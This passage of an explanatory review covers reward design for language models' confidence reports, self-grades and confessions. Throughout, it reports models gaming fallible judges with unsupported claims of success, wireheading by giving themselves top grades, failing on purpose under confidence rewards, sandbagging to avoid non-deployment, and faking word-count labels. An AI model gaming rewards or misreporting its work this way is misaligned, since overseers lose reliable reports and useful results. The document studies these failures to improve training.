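The model lost accuracy on all four tests where it would otherwise have got fewer than half the answers right. On the four easier tests it gained slightly or lost about one point. Averaged over the five maths tests, the difference was less than one point (57.4% and 56.5%). Having to state a confidence seems to have lowered accuracy more, since the correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to.

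The formula for k = 1 suggests why performance on hard questions might suffer. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Raising p from zero to 10% therefore adds only 0.01 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The model still gets more reward by doing its best, but it has much less to gain from working on questions it rarely gets right. With k = 1/3, which *The Confidence Dichotomy* tried, going from zero to 10% adds 0.07.

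A result from Tan and colleagues also supports this. Their rule that penalizes overstated confidence more than understated confidence, described earlier, meets all three conditions, but it gives only about half as much reward as the Brier scheme for answers with a low chance of being right. With this reward, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy questions and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones. Training can therefore fail to find the best answers even when the conditions guarantee that doing one's best earns the most reward.

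Ma and colleagues have a different explanation. The rewards for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are right more often, because updates that favour right answers also raise its confidence, while updates that improve calibration lower it. This explanation is about how the model changes during training, so it doesn't contradict the proof that with k = 1 the best final behaviour is both accurate and calibrated.

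### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues propose separating the two rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the words before the marker, and the reward for accurate confidence applies only to the number after it. The answer then gets no credit for making the confidence accurate, so training does not encourage deliberate errors, however heavily the confidence reward is weighted.

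With this method, the model averaged 60.8% on the five maths tests, as good as the correctness-only model. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.128, slightly smaller than the 0.139 of the combined reward with k = 1 and far smaller than the 0.372 of the correctness-only model. Using the same confidence reward without separating the updates lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the gap to 0.258.

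The confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, although measured calibration was good. It penalizes the distance between the stated confidence and a target, which combines the success rate across all responses to the question with whether that one response was right. Suppose the two parts count equally and a model is right 80% of the time. The target is then 90% when the response is right and 40% when it is wrong. A model that can't tell which case it is in does best by stating 90%, even though it is right only 80% of the time.

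Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation with the Brier score. They took the model already trained for correctness and applied the confidence reward only to the text after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, whereas applying the same reward to the whole response had reduced it to zero. But calibration was worse than with the combined reward (a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.03), and the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They suspect the first round of training made the model a poor starting point.

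Training the answer and the confidence separately removes the reward for failing on purpose, but training the confidence can still change the answers indirectly because the same network produces both.

### Which questions can be paid for without distorting the choice?

Economists face the same problem when they pay people to guess their own performance accurately. In a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, participants solved arithmetic problems and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. Someone who expected to do badly could secure the bonus by doing very badly and guessing last place. Clark and Friesen (2009) noticed a similar incentive in their experiment and kept the payment for guesses small relative to the payment for the main task, which is the same remedy as a low k.

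Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, discuss both experiments and ask when such a payment can work. They require the payment to make the truthful report the person's only best report and to leave the person's best choices in the main task unchanged.

Their main example is a multiple-choice question with a fixed prize for the right answer. The researcher then asks how likely the chosen answer is to be right, and pays more if the person gave a higher probability to what turned out to be true. Someone who is unsure which option is right may still be certain that one of them is wrong. They can choose that option, say it is almost certainly wrong, and collect nearly the full payment for their stated probability. A model does the same thing when it answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

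According to the theorem, a researcher can always incentivize accurate answers to a question about a choice if the question is equivalent to asking for that choice's expected payoff. The question still qualifies if the researcher rescales the payoff or adds an amount that doesn't depend on the choice. In the multiple-choice example, the chance of being right is the expected payoff divided by the prize, so the question qualifies. For choices of this kind, no other questions about the choice qualify.

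Passing means that some payment rule works, but many proper scoring rules still fail. Pęski and Stewart use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism described earlier, with a bet on the person's own answer. A person who truthfully reports a probability q has an expected payment of half the prize times 1 + q². This rises with q, so the person also gets the largest expected payment for the belief by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

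The q² also appears in the model's reward with k = 1, where an honest attempt is worth p². The two schemes are equivalent. Suppose the prize is 1 point and the reported probability is r. Averaged over the random draw, the mechanism gives r + (1 − r²)/2 if the answer is right and (1 − r²)/2 if it is wrong. Both amounts equal one half plus half the reward that Damani and colleagues give for the same answer and confidence. The mechanism therefore includes a reward for being right, in exactly the proportion that k = 1 requires, so the prize can be made any size without giving anyone a reason to fail.

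When a test has several questions, it matters exactly what people are asked to predict. A researcher can ask people for their expected score and pay for accuracy without distorting their test answers. This doesn't work if the researcher asks for the chance that their score exceeds some threshold. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks the same question four times, with four options each time. A person who picks a different option each time is certain to get exactly one right, and can truthfully report a 100% chance of scoring above zero. If their favourite option has a 40% chance of being right, picking it every time would give a higher expected score, 1.6 instead of 1, but only a 40% chance of scoring above zero. A large enough payment for an accurate report would therefore lead them to pick a different option each time, even though this lowers their expected score.

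Other questions give people a reason to manipulate the outcome unless the prize for the report is small enough. One example asks people how much they expect to improve between the first and second half of a test. They could increase their improvement by deliberately doing badly in the first half, but this doesn't pay as long as the expected prize for right answers is at least as large as the expected prize for the report.

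Many tasks have more than two levels of success. Pęski and Stewart show that for many of these, no reward scheme can safely elicit the probability that a choice was the best one. They recommend asking instead how much worse the choice is likely to be than the best available option, which can always be elicited safely. For a model that writes code or research plans, this would mean asking it to predict its score, or how far that score will fall short of the best one. Someone must still be able to measure the score correctly, a problem the next section discusses.

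### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Pęski and Stewart assume that the option a person marks doesn't affect which option is right. Similarly, when a model states its confidence after answering, the stated confidence can't affect whether the answer is right. A public forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, because people may act on it.

Suppose a team reads a model's forecast of whether it will meet a deadline, and a higher forecast makes the team work harder. The chance of success is 36% after a forecast of 0% and rises by 4 points for every 10 points in the forecast. A forecast of 60% is then exactly right, because it leads to a 60% chance of success, and its average Brier penalty is 0.240. A forecast of 80% leads to only a 68% chance of success, but its average penalty is lower, at 0.232. Being wrong by 12 percentage points adds 0.014 to the penalty, but the outcome is also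 easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.022.

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the report cannot change p(1 − p). Here it does, so even a proper scoring rule rewards a false forecast. Multiplying the reward by ten leaves the highest-scoring forecast at 80% and makes the gain from it ten times as large. The distortion shrinks quickly when the forecast has less influence. If the accurate forecast is again 60%, but each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of success by only 1 point, the highest-scoring forecast is about 61%.

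Forecasts can also be accurate and still do harm. For example, a widely read model might predict whether a bank will fail. If it states 95%, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. If it states 40%, most customers stay and the bank fails 40% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the average penalty is 0.05 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so the model scores better with the forecast that ruins the bank. As with confidence reward hacking, the reports stay accurate while the reward distorts the event they describe.

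People can behave similarly. When experimenters pay players both for their results in a repeated game and for predicting each other's moves, the players may settle into predictable moves to collect the prediction payment. Pęski and Stewart credit this observation to Nyarko and Schotter (2002).

A developer can avoid rewarding such influence by training on events that have already happened, or by keeping each forecast from anyone who could act on it until the outcome is known. The forecast then can't affect the outcome, so the usual proof applies. People may still act on the model's forecasts after training, but training won't have rewarded the model for steering them.

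## What happens when the reward depends on a fallible judge or on the model's own grade?

If a judge makes mistakes, a larger reward for convincing reports favours honesty only when the judge catches false denials more often than it rejects true admissions; otherwise it favours denial. In recent experiments, model judges often gave credit for claims of success that the response didn't support, and in some of them further training made the problem worse. If a model's own grade sets its reward, it always gets the most reward by giving itself the top grade, however poor the work.

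### When does admitting a fault pay?

The following model is this reference's own simplification, not a published result. Suppose a language model has misbehaved and has to report on it. If the judge accepts the report, the model earns w. An admission also costs C in other rewards, for instance because the developer then withholds the reward for the task. The judge catches a false denial with probability d and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability e. On average, admitting earns w(1 − e) − C and denying earns w(1 − d), so admitting pays when

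w(d − e) > C.

The table compares two judges when the model loses 1 point for an admission. The better judge catches 60% of false denials and rejects 10% of true admissions. The worse judge catches 20% and rejects 40%.

| Reward w | Better judge: admit | Better judge: deny | Worse judge: admit | Worse judge: deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
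| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

With the better judge, honesty earns more reward than denial once w exceeds 2, and its advantage then grows with w. With the worse judge, denial always earns more, and raising w from 1 to 10 increases its advantage from 1.2 points to 3.

A judge can also be too lenient to help much. If it catches 10% of denials and rejects 2% of admissions, d is still greater than e, but w has to exceed 12.5 before honesty earns more reward than denial.

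OpenAI scores confessions separately, so C should be zero. An honest report then earns more reward than a denial if d is greater than e, and less if d is smaller, whatever the size of w.

The judge also has to score models that did nothing wrong. Suppose it rejects a true denial with probability f and detects a false confession with probability g. If confessing again carries a penalty of C, a false confession earns more than a true denial when w(f − g) > C. For a judge that rejects 40% of true denials and detects 10% of false confessions, this happens once w exceeds about 3.3C. Developers who make a judge more likely to reject denials therefore need to check that it still accepts true ones.

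These error rates can change during training, because the model learns which denials the judge accepts. Suppose the better judge catches 60% of plain denials but only 5% of detailed ones that describe checks the model never made. If one denial in 50 is detailed, the judge's measured catch rate is 59%, and a larger reward looks safe. But however large the reward, a detailed denial earns 0.95w on average, more than the 0.9w − C for an admission. Once training has made detailed denials common, the judge's catch rate falls far below 59%.

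### What judges give credit for

Most evidence on the errors of model judges comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria an answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The table shows errors as a share of all verdicts.

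| Judge | Medical: credited wrongly | Medical: refused wrongly | Science: credited wrongly | Science: refused wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All four judges were too generous more often than too strict, and the weakest hardly ever denied deserved credit. Judges like this would probably reject few true admissions and catch few false denials. The figures don't give d and e directly, because the judges scored answers to medical and science questions, not statements about the model's own conduct.

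Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted about 53,000 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. A judge that makes the same errors might accept a confession that includes one fault and omits another.

Judges also mistakenly trust models' self-reports about the quality of their answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In one training recipe, the model first imitated answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and was told to maximize its score, then went through reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's responses for mentions of the rubric or assurances of their own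 quality.

One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The response included a claim to have derived the result, but not the derivation. It was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. Another model's response, which supplied formulas, got 0.648.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged responses with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A script that checked the quotations accounted for only about 0.02 of the drop, so the judge could identify most of the empty claims when instructed to look for them. A developer can therefore sometimes raise d without a stronger judge.

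How the model was trained before reinforcement learning made a large difference. In a second recipe, the small model wrote its own answers and the larger model guided it word by word. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that imitation taught the first model to make such claims and that the judge's credit then reinforced them. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score, the model trained by imitation developed another trick, listing what an answer should discuss without discussing it. Regrading cut its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

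No one had asked these models to assess themselves, and the judge was supposed to score the answers. The results therefore show that a reward meant for good work can reward favourable self-reports.

Researchers usually struggle to tell which of a judge's preferences a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known preference to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found that the response contained self-praise. The total reward kept rising, while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

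| Test | Before training | Trained without the bonus | Trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Instruction following | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

The models trained with the bonus ended up worse than they started. On the instruction-following data, the model began to exploit the bonus only after about 478 steps, so a run stopped after a few hundred steps would not have shown the problem. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high for good responses as for poor ones, so the reward for good work may have held self-praise back at first.

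### Does more training widen the gap?

A weak judge often gives credit wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and compared the model's answers every 25 steps. When the training judge began to credit a criterion, they counted that credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

| Training judge | Medical: wrong share of new credit | Science: wrong share of new credit |
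|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So late in training against GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credit the model received was undeserved. On HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much on the medical questions.

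A judge that produces better results early in training can produce worse ones later. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges trained for the role with untrained ones. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the model taught by the trained judge reached a rating of 803 on a scale set by a better judge, but fell to 501 by step 460, when the model taught by the untrained judge was at 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the trained judge kept its advantage throughout.

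The gap between a judge's estimates and the truth doesn't always widen during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, rewarding each answer with a judge's estimate of the probability that it was right. They had first calibrated these estimates on 1,024 answers from other models. Over 100 steps, the gap remained stable and accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with an answer key (76.9%).

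The problem Wang, Hao and colleagues found took nearly five hundred steps to appear, so a hundred may be too few to reveal it. The judge was also too generous on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a model only on problems it mostly failed, the judge's estimates of the chance of a right answer averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right. A judge of self-reports with the same weakness would miss the most false claims on the tasks where the model fails most often.

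Developers who want to estimate d and e before choosing w should test the judge on reports they didn't use to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to adjust its instructions, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Testing also needs to continue during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes grading the model's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. One measure is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

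A stronger judge helps only with faults it is told to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less concise and less factually correct. Similarly, if a judge of confessions checks only a fixed list of faults, d is zero for any fault not on the list.

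### Rewarding a grade that matches the judge's

A developer can ask a model to grade its own work and reward it for agreeing with a separate judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Without such training, a model that wrote and graded a proof in a single response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

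During training, the model writes a proof, lists any problems with it and gives it a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the verifier's score for the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. The model earns the most for its self-assessment when its grade equals the verifier's score and the problems it lists are real.

Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw. If the verifier detects it, the proof earns nothing, and the model earns 0.24 for honestly grading the proof 0 but nothing for falsely grading it 1. If the verifier misses the flaw, the proof earns 0.76 regardless of the model's grade, and the model earns another 0.24 for the false grade but nothing more for the honest one.

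In the model above, C is zero because the grade doesn't affect the reward for the proof. The verifier rejects a true admission exactly when it misses the flaw, so e = 1 − d. Honest grading therefore earns more reward on average only if the verifier catches more than half of the flaws the model knows about. Giving the self-assessment a larger weight wouldn't change that threshold, but if it outweighed the proof, the model could earn more reward by failing on purpose, as described in the previous section.

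Shao and colleagues also had to deal with false admissions. When they trained the verifier on flawed proofs that experts had scored, it could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws, because its reasons weren't checked. They added a second checker that tests whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The checker's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

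The finished model usually identified real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete. When the model used its own grades to pick the best of 32 attempts, the verifier scored the chosen proofs well above the average attempt. These results suggest that rewarded self-grades can be informative when another system checks them, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the model's training as a verifier.

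### When the model's own grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026) removed the outside judge in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that sets one's reward instead of doing the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its work? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
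| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score; the grade is ignored |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarize a news article in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

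Africa and Ting prove that when a model's own grade sets its reward, its best choice is to give itself the top grade. If honest work earns at most r, where r is below 1, the model gains at least 1 − r each time it gives itself a 1 instead of doing honest work. This holds however much the model values future rewards, because the top grade remains available in every round.

The experiment matched the prediction. On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average self-grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the self-grade determined the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward.

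Grade inflation was smaller on tasks with clear answers. It was about 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition, and close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic when the grade was ignored. Mistral inflated its grades in the Selfgrade condition but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can exploit its grade while continuing to do the task.

A good summary can have a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, so a model might reasonably give itself 0.75 for a summary that scores 0.20. The gap of 0.55 therefore doesn't prove that the models were badly overconfident when their grades were ignored. Comparing the two conditions is more informative because both used the same prompt and scoring method. The gap was 0.37 wider when the grade set the reward. If the models whose grades were ignored wrote summaries as good as the control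 model's, about 0.15 of that difference came from worse summaries and the rest from higher grades.

Training still affected the model's grades when the reward ignored them. Africa and Ting updated the model on the answer and the grade together, so a high external score reinforced whatever grade the model had written next to the answer. The Honest condition therefore differs from one in which the model never receives any reward after grading itself.

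The Selfgrade condition rewards a favourable grade, whether or not it is accurate. The experiment shows that this kind of reward inflates self-reports, but it can't show what a reward for accurate grades would do. If the penalty had been the squared gap between the grade and the external score, the model would have lost 0.90 points for giving a grade of 1 to a summary that scored 0.05, and nothing for giving it a grade of 0.05. Africa and Ting also didn't vary the size of the reward.

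Some developers now use the model being trained as a judge, though less directly. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 grades responses against a rubric during its own training, and Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses. They note that neither developer reports whether these scores are calibrated. A rubric limits how freely a model can reward itself, but the model can still raise its reward by learning to grade more generously.

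### When people's grades have consequences

Students face a mild version of the same incentive when their self-assessment counts towards their mark. *Summative self-assessment in higher education* (Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues, 2012) studied 122 first-year students at the University of Cádiz who took one of two courses with the same professor. Before the final exam, the students gave themselves a mark out of 10, which counted for 5% of the final mark in one course and nothing in the other.

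| | Self-mark didn't count | Self-mark counted for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the professor's mark | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Average self-mark minus professor's mark | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Range of differences | −1.1 to +2.3 | −2.4 to +4.1 |

When the mark counted, some students overrated themselves by more and others underrated themselves by more. The ten students whose marks differed most from the professor's were all among those whose marks counted. In interviews, some said they had wanted the highest mark possible, while others had marked themselves down to avoid looking selfish or because the task made them anxious. Rewarding a favourable grade therefore made some people's reports too modest, which a simple calculation of payoffs wouldn't predict.

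The evidence is weak, however. Tejeiro and colleagues didn't assign students to the courses at random, and the average overrating wasn't statistically significant in either group. The difference between the two correlations isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.19 by a standard test). The incentive was also small, since raising a self-mark from 7 to 10 added only 0.15 points to the final mark. The average student in this group claimed 7.7, even though a 10 would have counted in full.

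The evidence is stronger that people judge others more leniently when their ratings have consequences. In *Where all the Children are Above Average* (1998), Jawahar and Williams pooled 22 studies of performance ratings, mostly of other people. Ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings used for research or staff development. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations in real workplaces but 0.09 in laboratory studies.

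Managers may inflate ratings to avoid an awkward conversation or to get a raise for someone they like. A separate model judge has no obvious incentive like these to inflate grades, but a model that grades its own responses during training earns more reward when it gives higher grades.

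## Does rewarding confessions make models more honest?

OpenAI's confession training made a model's reports of its own faults more complete, but may not have made those reports more honest. The model already confessed fairly well without the training, and the developers found no case, before or after, of it deliberately omitting a fault. Training on written examples of admissions, with no reward, has led models to reveal things they otherwise concealed, but the training recipe that does this best also makes them answer more questions wrongly. No study found so far has varied the size of a reward for confessions, so the evidence on size comes from related experiments.

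### How the method works

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to confess. The request comes in a system message, which the user doesn't write. The list of instructions described earlier also includes goals the user only implied, and the model has to explain each verdict. The confession ends with anything that was ambiguous or a close call.

A separate judge model scores the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the verdicts are and how well it covers uncertainties. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the judge works from the user's request, the answer and the confession. It needs no answer key, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special honesty tests.

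The judge's score applies only to the confession, so a model that rigged a test keeps any reward it earned by doing so and can earn more by admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds. A model also can't gain by failing on purpose so that it has something easy to confess, a strategy that resembles confidence reward hacking, because the answer gets no credit for the confession.

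For the same reason, a confession does not discourage the misbehaviour it describes. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to monitor models, and models still misbehave. According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), in September 2026 the company disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the model on twelve evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour, using tasks that differed from those in training. The evaluations covered reward hacking, made-up facts, scheming, ignored instructions and conflicts between instructions of different priority. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

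That average is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so it doesn't show by itself how likely a given violation is to go unreported. A figure of 4.4% would mean that the model hid or missed about 9% of its violations if it misbehaved in half of its responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. They gave another judge a description of the bad behaviour each evaluation was meant to provoke. The judge checked whether the confession named that behaviour as the reason for a failed objective, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, left it out or denied it.

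Training made the model much more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure. Before training, it more often wrote that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred. Training changed little when the model had done nothing wrong, because the untrained model usually correctly denied misbehaving or didn't raise the subject.

Confessions appeared to get worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. Since a judge can't easily check a model's reasons, the training may have rewarded admitting the wrong answers more reliably than admitting the reason for them.

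A confession also covers only what the form asks about. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either the confession or the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), the monitor often did worse with the confession. Many of those tests measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. That kind of influence isn't a broken instruction and has no obvious place in the confession. On some tests, adding the confession helped.

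### Honesty or thoroughness?

Samuel Marks, whose group at Anthropic also trains models to report on themselves, doubts that these gains come from greater honesty. He argues that training can correct dishonest reports only in situations where the model would otherwise give them. OpenAI added confessions to ordinary training tasks, which gave the model no particular reason to lie when asked about its answer, so its confessions during training were probably honest from the start.

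Boaz Barak, one of the method's developers, accepts part of this. He agrees that GPT-5 Thinking confesses quite well without being trained to, and that the evaluations were chosen to provoke bad answers rather than dishonest confessions. The developers had already examined the trained model's failures to confess and traced them to confusion or ambiguous instructions. When Marks asked about the untrained model, Barak's colleague Gabriel Wu reported that a similar check had found no deliberate omissions in that model either.

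If neither version was hiding anything, something else must explain the improvement. Marks first suggested that the model had learned to write the kind of confession the training judge scored highly. Wu replied that the training judge had general instructions to score accuracy, while the evaluations used a different prompt about one specific behaviour. Marks then dropped that explanation.

Wu identified a subtler problem. The training judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and these contain more sentences that an evaluator could read as an admission. If this affected the results, false confessions should also have become more common, and they did increase slightly on some evaluations.

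Marks now thinks the training made the model more thorough, for instance by teaching it to check more of its answer before reporting. Wu finds this plausible but doesn't rule out that the model also became more honest. He also argues that for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest.

The distinction may matter little to a user who wants to know what went wrong, but it matters more for predicting how a model will behave when it has an incentive to conceal something. If a model doesn't tend to hide its faults, being more careful will lead it to report more of them, but the same care could help another model make up a better cover story. Marks would therefore like to see the method tested in cases where a model lies in its confessions before any confession training. Barak is more interested in scaling up the training to see whether its benefits hold.

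### Training against a weak judge

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the model did learn to cheat. A weaker model judged both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, for example by asking for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting.

During training, the model found ways to exploit this. The judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, so the scores it gave rose while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting less accurate. In one letter, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of how many words the sentence had. But in the confession that followed, it reported that it had not met the word counts and mentioned the labels it had added.

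The confessions became more accurate during training, even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly every failure to meet the word counts. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had met the requirements. This counts against the possibility that the model had simply learned to confess every time because the judge accepted admissions.

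Their explanation, mentioned earlier, is that an admission is easier to produce and check than a convincing lie. For example, a judge that can't find a miscounted sentence in a long letter may still be able to check it if the confession points it out. But the main answer is that faking can earn more reward, as when a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution.

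Under the model of when admitting pays, honesty still earns more because the judge rejects very few true admissions, even though it misses many false denials. The word-count task suits this argument well because the fault is easy to state and, once stated, easy to check. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the AI model could describe its fault only in terms the judge couldn't verify.

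This experiment also lacks a control. OpenAI compared a confession-trained model with one trained without confessions in its main experiments, but not in this one, so nobody knows how the model's confessions would have changed if it had learned to fool the judge without being rewarded for confessing. One of the developers expects that the confessions' accuracy would have stayed flat. Marks expects that it wouldn't have fallen and might have risen. He bases this on unpublished experiments in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then had to identify cheating.

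Barak and colleagues find that models confess intentional misbehaviour more reliably than faults caused by confusion, which lends Marks some support. If training turns accidental miscounts into deliberate tricks, the faults become easier to report, and confessions could improve even without a reward for confessing.

### When nobody rewards the admission

The closest evidence on the missing control comes from Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They first used examples to teach small models to report failed attempts. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, in which the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The reward depended only on whether the expression worked, so admitting a failure earned nothing.

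Feng and colleagues repeated this training many times. The runs ended with fairly similar puzzle skills but very different habits of admitting failure.

| Model and what differed between runs | Runs | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, random seed | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| OLMo-2-1B, random seed | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, only the rounding of calculations | 6 | 19–85% | 33–46% |
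| Qwen2.5-32B, asked for reports in the prompt | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |

The figures for the largest model come from a cautious automatic detector, but human readers' judgements put the model's range at 17–100%. In another test, Feng and colleagues saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final share of admitted failures ranged from 11% to 88%.

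On average, though, training barely changed how often the models admitted failure. Before reinforcement learning, the main model admitted 68% of its failures. Afterwards, the average over 20 runs was 63%, with ten runs above the starting level and ten below. The spread across runs suggests a standard error of about 4 points, so the 5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

This makes the flat line that Barak's side predicted reasonable as an average, but a poor prediction for any one run. A single control run of OpenAI's experiment could have ended far above or below its starting point, so comparing one run with confession training to one without would have shown little. The analogy is limited because the puzzle's grader was exact and the models couldn't learn to fool it.

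Part of the variation arises because a model admits failure only in failed attempts, and reinforcement learning makes those attempts less likely, including the admissions in them. This effect worked against admissions in all 517 groups with both successes and failures that Feng and colleagues examined. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, they kept the puzzle reward from affecting the wording of the report, and the share of failures that the model admitted rose by an average of 19 percentage points. OpenAI's separate confession reward offers similar protection. In larger follow-ups, however, this separation didn't reliably reduce the differences between runs.

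An explicit rule made a behaviour more consistent. When examples taught a model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to use it, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses after reinforcement learning. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A reward for confessions might likewise help by specifying when the model should admit something, even if the model had no tendency to lie. Feng and colleagues also made the rate of admissions vary less without rewarding them, by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting version on failed attempts. With this penalty, the small models solved fewer puzzles, while a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more.

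### Learning from examples of admissions

Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward. The developer supplies a dialogue and trains the model to make the supplied replies more likely. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the school-level questions described earlier. They trained the model on both the answers and the follow-up replies, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

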